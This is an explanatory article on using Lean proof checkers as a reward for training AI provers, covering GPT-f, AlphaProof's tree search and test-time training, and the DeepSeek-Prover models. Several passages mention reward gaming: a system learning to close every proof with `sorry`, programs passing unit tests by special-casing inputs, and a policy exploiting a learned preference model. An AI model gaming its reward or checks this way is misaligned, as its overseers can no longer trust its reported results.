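# Formal proof checkers as a source of reward for training AI, and their effect on general capabilities

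## What a proof checker does and how its verdict becomes a reward

A formal proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier theorems. Checkers are usually part of a proof assistant, which is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs in an exact artificial language. Rocq and Isabelle are well-known proof assistants, but most recent AI work on formal proof uses Lean, which is also an open-source programming language.

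AI researchers also use such checkers to train AI systems. The system writes many proofs, the checker accepts some and rejects the rest, and training makes the system more likely to produce proofs like the accepted ones. The verdict, used this way, is a checker reward. Checker rewards are one kind of verifiable reward, which an automatic test of correctness computes without relying on anyone's opinion. A prover is an AI system trained mainly to write formal proofs. One of the best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

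### A very short theorem

The tutorial chapter Lean's *Tactics* begins with a theorem about as small as theorems get. With the letters changed and the proof slightly rearranged, it looks like this:

```
theorem sandwich (A B : Prop) (hA : A) (hB : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
  apply And.intro hA
  apply And.intro hB
  exact hA
```

The first line is the statement. `A` and `B` stand for any two propositions, `hA` is a proof of `A` that the theorem takes for granted, and `hB` is a proof of `B`. After the last colon comes the claim, "A and B and A", which Lean groups as "A and (B and A)". The word `by` announces that tactics follow. A tactic is a command that advances the proof by changing the goals still to be proved. Lean displays a goal with the assumptions to the left of the sign ⊢ and the claim to the right, so the proof goes through these states:

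```
at the start                hA : A, hB : B ⊢ A ∧ B ∧ A
after apply And.intro hA    hA : A, hB : B ⊢ B ∧ A
after apply And.intro hB    hA : A, hB : B ⊢ A
after exact hA              no goals left
```

`And.intro` is the rule that combines a proof of X and a proof of Y into a proof of "X and Y". The first tactic applies the rule and supplies `hA` for the left half, which leaves the right half to prove. The second does the same with `hB`. The third supplies `hA`, which proves the remaining goal. If the third tactic were `exact hB`, Lean would report an error, because `hB` proves the wrong proposition.

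While the tactics run, they build a single object, the proof term:

```
fun A B hA hB => ⟨hA, ⟨hB, hA⟩⟩
```

This is a function that takes two propositions and a proof of each, and returns a pair whose second member is another pair (the angle brackets abbreviate `And.intro`). In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Checking a proof is therefore similar to a compiler checking that a function declared to return a number does return one. Lean's kernel does this by working out the type of the finished term and comparing it with the statement.

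The kernel is deliberately small. The handbook *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that it is isolated to make the whole system more trustworthy. The kernel checks only the term that the tactics produce, so its verdict doesn't depend on whether the tactics are long, clever or full of mistakes, or whether a language model guessed every one of them. The current Lean tutorial illustrates this with a longer and a shorter script that produce an identical term.

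Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing the placeholder `sorry`, which closes any goal. Lean accepts the file with a warning. `sorry` relies on an axiom named `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to the Lean documentation. This is convenient for a person sketching a long proof, but if a training program rewarded every file that compiled, the system being trained would soon learn to use `sorry` for every proof. Lean tracks the axioms on which each proof depends, so the program can reject any proof that depends on `sorryAx`. Faults in the checker itself (soundness bugs) are rarer and harder to guard against.

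Almost no real proof starts from the axioms. People writing proofs in Lean import Mathlib, its main shared library of definitions and theorems, and build on that. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of which Lean generates automatically. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says the library has over two million lines and covers most of an undergraduate degree, much of graduate school and some research topics. AI training uses Mathlib both as a collection of human proofs to imitate and as the set of facts a new proof may cite.

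### Why checking is cheap and finding a proof is not

The kernel mechanically goes through the term and confirms that each piece fits the next. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark for Lean proof checkers, estimates how much processor time this takes from instruction counts. In its *Test "mathlib"*, the official kernel rechecks the complete library, 112.1 million lines in exported form, in 33.7 minutes, and the fastest independent checker takes 63 seconds. These times exclude running the tactics. On Rothgang's count of theorems, the official kernel averages less than a hundredth of a second per theorem. A short term can take much longer if the kernel has to unfold definitions repeatedly, and one test file of about 110 kilobytes takes the official kernel 14 seconds. But a training program can set a time limit and count anything slower as a failure.

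Whoever writes the proof has to search for it. There are many tactics to try at every goal, and several of them take an argument that the writer has to invent, such as a number with the required property or an intermediate lemma that the problem doesn't mention. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes the set of possible moves as infinite, which makes theorem proving harder than Go in this respect. Even if the search is limited to 32 candidate tactics at each goal, there are 32⁵, or about 34 million, possible sequences of five steps. The length of a statement also gives no useful bound on the length of its shortest proof.

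*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, an OpenAI prover. One evaluation of a version with roughly 700 million parameters took about 1,000 GPU hours for about 1,000 theorems, or about an hour per theorem, with four attempts at each. The model proved fewer than half of them. The kernel, by comparison, takes a hundredth of a second. The comparison is loose because the GPT-f evaluation did not use Lean and the two measurements are years apart, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

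The generator–verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* calls it "asymmetry of verification". Sudoku is a familiar example, since a puzzle is slow to solve but trivial to check. Other tasks have little or no gap, and checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some claims are harder to check than to produce. Anyone can propose a novel diet in a sentence, but testing it takes years. Wei also observes that people can widen the gap by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key. Formalization is laborious advance work of this sort, because somebody has to write the definitions and the statement in Lean before the kernel can check anything easily.

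### From verdict to reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system has a policy, which assigns a probability to each action it might take next. In a language model, the policy is the network itself, and the actions are the possible next pieces of text. Given a problem, the policy produces an attempt, and a reward function turns the attempt into a number. An update then adjusts the network so that attempts with high rewards become more likely, and the cycle repeats.

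With a checker reward the number can be as plain as r = 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and r = 0 if it does not. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to proof y of statement x. In the simplest method, each update moves the network's parameters in the direction

average over attempts of r · ∇ log π(y | x),

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change that raises the probability of attempt y fastest. Since r is 0 or 1, rejected attempts drop out of the average, and what remains is imitation of the accepted proofs. (Practical methods usually subtract the average reward first, so that failures count against the policy.) It follows that a statement on which every attempt fails teaches the system nothing. A proof with one bad step in the last line earns the same zero as gibberish.

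Other rewards fit into the same scheme, and they differ in what they can score.

| Reward | What it requires | What it can score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | People, or a model that predicts their ratings | Anything a person can judge, such as the tone of a letter | Mistakes that the rater does not notice |
| Known final answers | An answer key | Problems that end in a number or a short expression | The reasoning, and any problem of the form "prove that" |
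| Unit tests | Sample inputs with the expected outputs | What a program does on those inputs | What it does on all the others |
| Checker reward | A formal statement | Every step of a proof of that statement | Whether the statement is the right one, and whatever nobody has formalized |

Human ratings can be applied to the widest range of tasks, but they are the least reliable reward when a system is trained to maximize them. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a verifier: its acceptances track the truth, checking a candidate takes far less work than generating one, and a system in training cannot systematically win reward for false claims. According to the paper, only proof kernels, program execution and the rules of games now meet all three. To show how other verifiers can fail, it cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who optimized against a fixed model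 of human preferences. The model's score kept rising, but the quality it was supposed to measure rose and then fell.

A simulation in the same paper shows a milder version of this problem. Suppose a judge's scores correlate with true quality at ρ, and a program keeps whichever of N candidates the judge scores highest. The expected gain in true quality is then ρ times the gain from using a perfect judge. At ρ = 0.5 and N = 4,096, the gain with the simulated judge was 50.2 per cent of the gain with a perfect one, and a larger N does not raise that proportion. The errors in the simulation are random, whereas Gao's policy could learn where the errors were, which is presumably why its true quality fell instead of rising more slowly.

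The paper's inclusion of program execution needs a qualification. Running a program shows for certain what it did on that run, but unit tests cover only a sample of inputs, and a program can pass them all by handling those inputs as special cases. Answer keys have a similar weakness, since a solution with two errors that cancel out still gives the right number. They are also no help with a problem whose answer nobody knows yet, as Hubert and colleagues point out. A proof checker's reward avoids both problems with answer keys, because it needs no reference solution and even a lucky guess has to be a complete proof. However, a proof checker can't score a letter, a diagnosis or a theorem that exists only in English.

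### Expert iteration and GPT-f

The oldest way to train a language model on a checker's verdicts, and the easiest to understand, is expert iteration. The model tries to prove many statements and trains on the proofs the checker accepts, then the improved model tries the statements again. The term comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), a paper about the board game Hex. There, a slow search through possible moves was the "expert" and a fast neural network was the "apprentice". The apprentice learned to imitate the expert's moves and then guided the next search, which made the expert stronger.

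GPT-f introduced this kind of loop to theorem proving with language models in 2020. It used Metamath, an older and more minimal formal language than Lean, with a library of about 38,000 proofs. Polu and Sutskever first trained the network on web text and mathematical material, then on steps from the human proofs, so that it could suggest a step for a given goal. To prove a theorem, GPT-f sampled 32 steps for a goal, discarded those that the Metamath checker rejected, added the resulting subgoals to a tree and moved to the most promising goal. In each round of the loop, GPT-f searched for proofs of the statements in its training set and added the proofs it found to the training data. It also labelled every goal it had visited as proved or unproved and learned to predict the label. This predictor, called a value function, guided the next round of search.

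Two rounds of the loop raised the larger model's success on held-out theorems from 42.56 to 47.21 per cent. Adding the new proofs without the value function raised it to only 43.15 per cent. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from learning which goals were unlikely to lead to a proof, which required failed branches as well as accepted proofs. A smaller model did gain from the proofs alone, rising from 34.79 to 38.34 per cent. Earlier training on ordinary text and mathematics had a larger effect than either the new proofs or the value function, lifting the larger model from 31.58 to 42.56 per cent before the loop began. The result on the final test set, 56.22 per cent against 21.16 for the best previous system, was also helped considerably by allowing 32 attempts per theorem instead of four.

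In 2021 Han and colleagues applied GPT-f to Lean, and a year later Polu and colleagues used Lean to run what they called expert iteration on some 25,000 Mathlib statements. In each round they retrained the original base model on all the successful searches so far. Over eight rounds, the success rate at the first attempt on held-out Mathlib theorems rose from 56.3 to 62.6 per cent. The loop did much better than a system that used the same amount of computation for search and never retrained. They also found that the statements needed no proofs attached, provided that their difficulty varied enough, a result that shaped much of the later work. The model proved the easy statements, learned from them and moved on to harder ones. Because a prover needs somebody to supply theorems, while a Go program can always play against itself, Polu and colleagues suggested that continued self-improvement might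 come down to generating suitable statements.

Polu and Sutskever argued that proving theorems very likely requires general and flexible reasoning, so "an advance in theorem proving is also an advance in reasoning more broadly". If they were right, anyone who builds a better checker, a larger library or a richer supply of formal problems also helps make AI more capable in general, whatever the purpose of the work.

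The same verdict that trains a prover also lets people rely on its work without trusting it. Suppose an AI system gives its human overseers a ten-thousand-line proof that a piece of software never reveals a password. The overseers cannot follow the argument and have no particular reason to trust the system, but they can run the kernel. If it accepts the proof, they need to read carefully only the statement and the definitions behind it. Training and oversight use the same software and libraries, so safety researchers cannot easily improve these for one purpose without also improving them for the other. It is an open question whether their work helps people oversee AI more than it speeds up the development of the systems that need overseeing.

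## How AlphaProof learns by searching for proofs in Lean

GPT-f and its successors showed that a language model can improve by training on proofs that a checker has accepted. AlphaProof uses the same kind of training loop on a far larger scale. Its search method comes from AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. A proof has no opponent, so Hubert and colleagues treat theorem proving in Lean as a single-player game.

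A position in the game is Lean's list of open goals with their assumptions, which the network reads as text. A move is a tactic, also written as text. Lean runs the tactic and either returns the new goals or reports an error. The game ends when no goals remain or the attempt reaches its compute limit.

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic it applies. The return from a position is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the proof, so it is minus the number of tactics still needed. In the proof of `sandwich` in the previous section, the return is −3 at the start, −2 after the first tactic and −1 after the second. Lean still determines whether an attempt has succeeded, and the −1 per tactic encourages AlphaProof to find short proofs.

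The arithmetic changes when a tactic splits a goal into parts. Suppose the parts need 3 and 5 more tactics. The natural thing would be to add everything up, which gives −1 − 3 − 5 = −9. Hubert and colleagues count only the longest branch:

−1 + min(−3, −5) = −6.

AlphaProof uses the minimum of the subgoals' returns, rather than their sum, to encourage splits into parts of similar difficulty. If eight tactics of work remain after a split, an even division into 4 and 4 has a return of −5, while a division into 1 and 7 has a return of −8. Under the sum, both would have a return of −9, so the system would have no reason to prefer the even split. A side effect of using the minimum is that extra branches don't lower the return unless one is longer than the longest existing branch, so a proof with dozens of short cases can score as well as a proof with two.

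When a goal splits into several parts, AlphaProof works on each part separately. For each one, it copies the proof state and closes all the other parts with a private placeholder axiom similar to `sorry`. The ordinary Lean program then checks each finished proof together with the original statement, and a further check rejects any proof that uses axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

The team worked to make Lean fast and stable enough for AlphaProof. They compiled common tactics to C, which made some of them six times faster, and put a time limit on every tactic. They also capped the size of whole numbers, because a single tactic could otherwise start a calculation with an extremely large one.

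### The network and the search tree

The network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Given a goal, it outputs a policy, from which AlphaProof samples tactics to try, and a value. The value estimates the return, which amounts to estimating how many tactics the longest branch of the remaining proof will need.

AlphaProof uses the network's policy and value to grow a tree of positions, one simulation at a time. A simulation starts at the original theorem and follows tactics down the tree until it reaches a goal that the search has not yet expanded. The policy proposes six tactics for that goal. Lean runs them, and AlphaProof discards the ones that fail. If two tactics lead to the same position, AlphaProof keeps the one that is shorter and quicker to run. Finally, it passes the network's value for the goal back up the path to influence the next simulation.

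On the way down, the search picks the tactic with the highest score at each goal:

score = Q + c · π^(1/τ) · √N / (n + 1)

N is the number of visits to all the tactics at this goal, and n is the number to this one. Q measures how promising the tactic looks. It equals 0.99^(d − 1), where d is the estimated number of tactics left, so Q is 0.95 when the proof seems 6 tactics away and 0.61 when it seems 50 away. The rest of the formula is a bonus for tactics that the search has rarely tried. It depends on π, the probability that the policy assigned to the tactic, and on c, which grows slowly with the number of visits.

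The supplement by Hubert and colleagues sets τ to 200, so the formula uses the 200th root of each tactic's probability. A probability of one half becomes 0.997, and one in a thousand becomes 0.966. Because these probabilities make so little difference once tactics have been proposed, the policy shapes the search almost entirely through which tactics it proposes. An untried tactic also starts with an estimate 32 tactics worse than the network's estimate for the goal, so the search tends to follow a promising line for a while before trying alternatives.

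The number of possible tactics is unlimited, so the right one may not be among the first six. AlphaProof therefore samples more tactics at goals it visits often. With the published settings, a goal gets a second batch of six after about 2,150 visits and a third after about 6,800.

An ordinary goal in the search tree is an OR node, because one successful tactic is enough, and the search favours the tactic that seems to lead to the shortest proof. A goal split into parts is an AND node, because every part needs a proof. At an AND node, the search replaces Q with 1 − Q, so it favours the unproved part that looks hardest, since a proof of the easy part is useless if the hard part has none. If two parts seem to need 3 and 5 tactics, it favours the one that seems to need 5. An AND node passes the minimum value of its parts back up the tree, in line with the definition of the return.

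AlphaProof never has to commit to a tactic the way a chess program has to commit to a move and wait for a reply. It therefore keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any part of it until it finds a proof or runs out of simulations.

### Three stages of training

The network first learned to predict text by going through about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of computer code and mathematics roughly 50 times. The team excluded all Lean code from this data, partly to keep the network from memorizing formal solutions to the test problems. The network then trained on about 300,000 state–tactic pairs from Mathlib, each consisting of a goal and the tactic that a human author used on it. This second stage taught the network Lean's syntax and began training it to estimate how long proofs tend to be. It took only about 10 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's TPU AI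 chips running for a day).

The third stage, reinforcement learning, took about 80,000 TPU-days, the equivalent of 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Polu and colleagues had already found that a prover can learn from statements without proofs if their difficulty varies enough. A version of Google's language model Gemini produced about 80 million such statements for AlphaProof by translating around 1 million ordinary problems into Lean.

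The translations were not always accurate, and a mistranslated theorem may be false. For each task, AlphaProof therefore chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to try to prove the statement or disprove it. Disproving a statement means proving its negation, so a disproof is made of goals and tactics like any other proof, and the network can learn from it in the same way. For example, if a translation came out as "every even number is divisible by 4", a successful disproof would teach the network something about producing a counterexample. The drawback is that at least half of the tasks are impossible, because a statement and its negation cannot both have proofs.

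After each success, AlphaProof adds the goal-tactic pairs from the proof or disproof to a store of up to 60 million. The network trains on batches with 90 per cent of their pairs from this store and 10 per cent from Mathlib. The policy learns to reproduce the tactic in each pair, and the value function learns to predict the return from the goal. Failed attempts are not stored, so the value function trains only on goals that were eventually proved. It learns how long a proof is likely to be, but it is not directly trained to recognize goals that have no proof. GPT-f's value function, by contrast, also learned from unproved goals.

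AlphaProof's training is closer to expert iteration than the comparison with AlphaZero might suggest. The policy imitates accepted proofs, and the reward of −1 affects it only indirectly, by steering the search towards shorter proofs. When Google DeepMind announced the system, Stanislas Polu, who co-wrote the GPT-f paper, bet that simple expert iteration would work just as well. A participant quoted his bet in an online Lean discussion, *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, which Wieser (2024) opened. Jason Rute replied there that learning through tree search had been much faster than expert iteration in an earlier prover from Meta.

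### Choosing what to attempt

With 80 million statements available, the choice of which to work on matters a great deal, because AlphaProof learns little from problems it always solves and gets no proofs to learn from if it never solves a problem. A program that Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker records recent attempts on each problem and uses that record to choose the next one.

| Record of the problem | Weight in the choice |
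|---|---|
| New, or with fewer than 8 attempts so far | 1 |
| Solved in some recent attempts but not in others | 1 |
| Still unsolved after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

The matchmaker also sets the search budget for each problem. The first attempt gets 250 simulations, and each recent failure raises the allowance by 17 per cent, up to a maximum of 16,000 after 27 failures. Easy problems therefore use little computing, and the system gives up on hard ones only gradually. In effect, the matchmaker builds a curriculum that adjusts to the network's ability, without anyone grading the problems by difficulty beforehand.

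The share of training statements that AlphaProof could prove or disprove rose throughout this stage, and its results on problems it had not trained on also improved. It also needed much less search, evidently because the network had learned much of what the search used to find by trial. With 300 simulations per problem, the final network solved about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems. Earlier versions did not reach that level with any amount of search the team tried.

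### Training on a single problem

If even a long search doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof can train further on variants of that problem. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning because it happens after the main training, when the system is already being used to solve problems.

To generate variants of a target problem, AlphaProof first prompts Gemini with examples from a collection of 791 problems paired with variants. Some of the variants Gemini writes are special cases or simplifications. Others are generalizations, lemmas that might help, or versions of the same idea in a similar setting. A separate program makes systematic small changes, such as altering one assumption. AlphaProof then generates further variants from the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds. Lean confirms that each variant is a well-formed statement, but nobody checks whether it is true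 or useful. This process produces several hundred thousand statements related to one problem.

AlphaProof then starts from a copy of the fully trained network and runs the same loop as before on the target and its variants. It tries to prove or disprove them, learns from the successes and tries again. The search budget starts at 125 simulations and doubles after each failure, so it grows faster than before. AlphaProof stops working on the problem once it proves the target.

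The method lets the network keep learning even while every attempt at the target fails. Many of the variants are easier, and by proving them the network can learn techniques that also apply to the original. Hubert and colleagues compare this to the mathematician George Pólya's advice to solve a related problem first when stuck. Because the kernel can check a proof of a new statement without an answer key, AlphaProof can work through hundreds of thousands of variants without human help.

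### Results at different budgets

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three collections of problems. The first, miniF2F, consists of high-school competition problems, and the team corrected several faulty statements in it. The second, formal-imo, has 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, it combines statements written at the company with others adapted from public sources. The third has 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. AlphaProof solved the following percentages of the problems:

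| Method and average computing per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Tree search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3 per cent of the Putnam problems, the best competing result the paper lists. AlphaProof solved five times that share with two minutes on one chip. The gap was narrower on miniF2F, where AlphaProof solved 96.3 per cent and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 88.9 per cent, though the two systems may have used different versions of the problems.

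A budget of 500 TPU-days per problem is 360,000 times as large as one of two TPU-minutes. Over the 258 problems in formal-imo, it comes to 129,000 TPU-days, more than all of the main reinforcement learning took.

It is hard to tell how much of the final improvement came from learning on variants and how much from the extra computing. The longest search used 12 TPU-hours per problem, and the longest test-time training used a thousand times as much. Between two minutes and 12 hours, tree search gained about 4 percentage points on formal-imo for every tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would have brought search to about 56 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for test-time training. The same calculation for the Putnam problems gives about 53 per cent, compared with 56.1 per cent. Search may well run into diminishing returns long before that point, in which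 case training on variants accounts for more of the improvement. The table does not include a search with as much computing as the longest test-time training, which would settle the question.

AlphaProof's success rate also varied widely by subject. At the highest budget, it solved 75.7 per cent of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6 per cent in algebra, but only 20.3 per cent in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. It had already solved 11.2 per cent of the combinatorics problems with two minutes of search.

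### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO is a cleaner test than old problems because its questions are new. Contestants attempt six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2024 Google DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed all its settings before the organizers released the problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers agreed to mark any solutions by the official rules.

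Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges had advised that the main interest was whether the system could solve the problems, not whether it could translate them under competition conditions. In a side experiment, the team's automatic translator produced correct versions of the three problems that AlphaProof solved. The remaining problem, in geometry, went to a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, because Mathlib lacked many of the concepts needed to state such problems.

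Four of the five problems in Lean required an answer as well as a proof. Problem 2, for example, is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers (a, b) for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is eventually constant as n grows. A proof checker can't be used on such a problem until someone proposes an answer, so the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could also run Python programs, generate 500 candidates for each problem. The candidates for each problem included the correct answer.

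AlphaProof then tried to refute each candidate answer, searching for up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98 per cent of those to Problem 2, but only 7 per cent of those to Problem 6. The division of labour worked well because Gemini's guesses did not need to be reliable. A wrong guess wasted at most some computing time, and Lean would not accept a proof of a false answer.

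AlphaProof needed two to three days of test-time training for each of Problems 1, 2 and 6. Hubert and colleagues report that Problem 6 was the hardest of the year and that only five contestants solved it.

 

AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Gowers and Myers gave full marks to all four solutions, for a total of 28 out of 42 points. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) places this score at the top of the silver-medal range, one point below gold. Fifty-eight of the 609 contestants won gold. In the discussion that Wieser opened, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician working on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, asked whether a system that needed three days could claim a medal, since the students would also have solved more in that time. This is a fair objection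 to the medal claim, but it matters less to the question of whether a checker reward can produce proofs this difficult.

The proofs look strange. In the same discussion, Floris van Doorn pointed out that the solution to Problem 2 begins with a proof by induction on the number 12. The first case contains the entire substantive argument, and the second is trivial. A human author would delete the induction, but AlphaProof's reward barely penalizes it. The induction adds one tactic, and the trivial case adds no further penalty because only the longest branch counts.

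The blog post *alphaproof and the imo* describes the proof for Problem 2 as close to one of the official solutions, apart from its order and ugly code. It uses the same key idea of working with remainders on division by ab + 1. Problem 6 concerns functions that satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair of inputs. Human solvers usually establish general properties of such a function first. AlphaProof instead applied the equations repeatedly and worked through a long series of cases, which the post calls a disappointing way to solve a hard problem. The minimum rule may have contributed to this, since it barely penalizes additional cases. Gowers was more impressed, and told Google DeepMind that a non-obvious construction in the solutions was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time.

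AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. In Problem 5, a snail has to cross a grid of hidden monsters, and the solver must find how many attempts it needs to guarantee success. The question is easy to understand, but writing it in Lean requires defining an attempt, what the snail knows after it, a strategy, and what it means for a strategy to be guaranteed to work. The experts failed to do this on the first day. Problem 3 concerns a sequence in which each new term is the number of times the previous term has appeared. It is easier to state, but the known solutions rely on inventing a way to organize the information, often a diagram. Two problems are weak evidence, but these results are consistent with the low score for combinatorics on formal-imo.

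In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread that Wieser (2025) started, a reader asked why the paper's benchmark figure marks the 2024 Problem 2 as unsolved when the paper also includes AlphaProof's proof of it. The discrepancy remains unexplained, but the competition used an earlier version of the system, so the two runs may have ended differently.

### Limits and later systems

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that few academic groups could afford this kind of training, and that several days per problem is too slow. They also limit their claims to competition mathematics, whose problems draw on a fixed set of concepts. Research often requires new definitions and theories, and AlphaProof has no way to judge which of those would be worthwhile. Buzzard similarly argued in 2024 that a small, well-defined list of techniques is enough for every IMO problem.

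AlphaProof's lead did not last. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that a version of Gemini scored 35 points at the 2025 IMO, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. For the 2025 Putnam competition, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists one Lean system that solved 11 of the 12 problems and two that solved all 12.

Google DeepMind has since made AlphaProof a component of a larger system, AlphaProof Nexus, in which language models write proofs, revise them in response to Lean's error messages and can call on AlphaProof. Zhang (张, 2026) reports in *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题* that the system solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted. A basic version, which relied mainly on a commercial language model and Lean, solved the same nine but needed more computing for the harder ones. *OEIS Open* (2026) found that general-purpose models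 resolved between 22 and 30 per cent of 492 open conjectures about whole-number sequences, against 9 per cent for AlphaProof Nexus at a similar cost. Specialized training and tree search were enough to reach Olympiad level in 2024, but language models that write proofs and use Lean's feedback now resolve more of these conjectures without them.

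## How DeepSeek-Prover and later language models learn to write whole proofs

AlphaProof runs each tactic in Lean before it chooses the next. Many other provers are language models that read a theorem statement and write a complete proof, which Lean checks only at the end. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) calls this approach execution-agnostic, because the model writes each step without seeing the results of earlier steps.

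A whole-proof model therefore has to predict the effect of every tactic itself. This is easy in the proof of `sandwich`, where `apply And.intro hA` leaves "B and A" to prove. It is much harder with a tactic such as `simp`, which simplifies a goal using a large stock of library facts and may leave something unexpected. Mistakes also do more damage than in a tree search, where a bad tactic ruins only one branch. If a model picks a workable tactic 95 per cent of the time and a single error ruins the proof, it will complete about 36 per cent of 20-step proofs and 8 per cent of 50-step proofs.

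Writing the whole proof at once is simpler than building it tactic by tactic. It needs no search tree or value function, and Lean runs once per attempt instead of once per tactic. Any language model can do it without special preparation, so whole-proof provers benefited directly as language models improved. Kripner and Straka nevertheless built a small tree-search prover, which solves 50.8 per cent of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts at each. It used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing. They leave open whether small models with search could compete with large language models on an equal budget.

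### DeepSeek-Prover and version 1.5

The Chinese company DeepSeek developed the best-documented series of whole-proof models. In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on mathematical text. The main problem was a shortage of Lean proofs to train it on, so the team collected about 870,000 competition problems from the web, had the model translate them into Lean, and kept the 712,073 translations that passed a quality filter. They then improved the model by expert iteration, using these translations as the theorems to prove.

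At least a fifth of the translations were false even after filtering. Like AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover therefore tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. It worked on each statement and its negation in parallel and stopped once it had proved either. The process eventually produced 8 million statements with proofs.

The trained model solved 46.3 per cent of the miniF2F test problems with 64 attempts at each. GPT-4 solved 23.0 per cent, and the best tree-search method in the comparison solved 41.0 per cent. The trained model's score rose slowly with more attempts, from 30.0 per cent with one attempt per problem to 50.0 per cent with 65,536.

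*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) followed three months later. Its team had noticed that the first version tended to apply powerful automatic tactics to a goal in Lean instead of working through a chain of deductions, as language models do when they solve problems in English. They used a larger model to add explanations to the training proofs as comments, with a full solution in ordinary language at the top and a note before individual tactics. Lean ignores comments when it checks a proof, but they affect what the prover writes because each tactic comes after the text that explains it.

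The new version could also recover from an error partway through a proof. Suppose it wrote `exact hA` as the second tactic of `sandwich`. Lean would report an error, because the remaining goal is "B and A". The system cuts the proof at the error, keeps the valid first line, adds Lean's description of the current goal as a comment, and lets the model continue. Xin and colleagues call this truncate-and-resume. Combining it with a tree search that gives a bonus for exploring new proof states raised the score on miniF2F from 60.2 to 63.5 per cent.

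The third addition was reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether Lean accepted each proof. With 128 attempts per problem, the original model solved 29.7 per cent of miniF2F. Imitating proofs raised this to 50.4 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6 per cent. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook exercises, reinforcement learning raised the score from 15.9 to 18.2 per cent. Xin and colleagues argue that this stage improved the model's abilities, because the gain persisted as they allowed more attempts. They may be right, but the gains amount to about three problems on miniF2F and four on ProofNet. Nearly all the progress up to this point came from imitating proofs that Lean had accepted.

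### How DeepSeek-Prover-V2 splits a theorem

By 2025, general-purpose models could plan the solution to a hard problem in English but often failed to turn the plan into a complete Lean proof. Small provers were better at writing Lean but worse at planning. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the plan, and a 7-billion-parameter prover proved the individual steps in Lean.

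DeepSeek-V3 first analyses the theorem in ordinary language and then writes a sketch of the proof in Lean. A sketch for a very easy theorem might look like this:

```
theorem cube (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 - 6 * x + 9 = 0) : x ^ 3 = 27 := by
  have h1 : (x - 3) ^ 2 = 0 := by sorry
  have h2 : x = 3 := by sorry
  norm_num [h2]
```

The theorem is that if a real number x satisfies x² − 6x + 9 = 0, then x³ = 27. The word `have` introduces an intermediate fact, or subgoal, that later lines can use. The sketch has two subgoals, and each ends in the placeholder `sorry` because DeepSeek-V3 stated it without proving it. The last line is an ordinary tactic that substitutes 3 for x and does the arithmetic.

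The system next turns each subgoal into a theorem of its own and gives it the earlier subgoals as assumptions. The second one becomes:

```
theorem cube_h2 (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 - 6 * x + 9 = 0)
    (h1 : (x - 3) ^ 2 = 0) : x = 3 := by
```

The small prover works on each of these separately. If it proves them all, the system replaces the `sorry`s with the proofs, which completes the proof of the original theorem.

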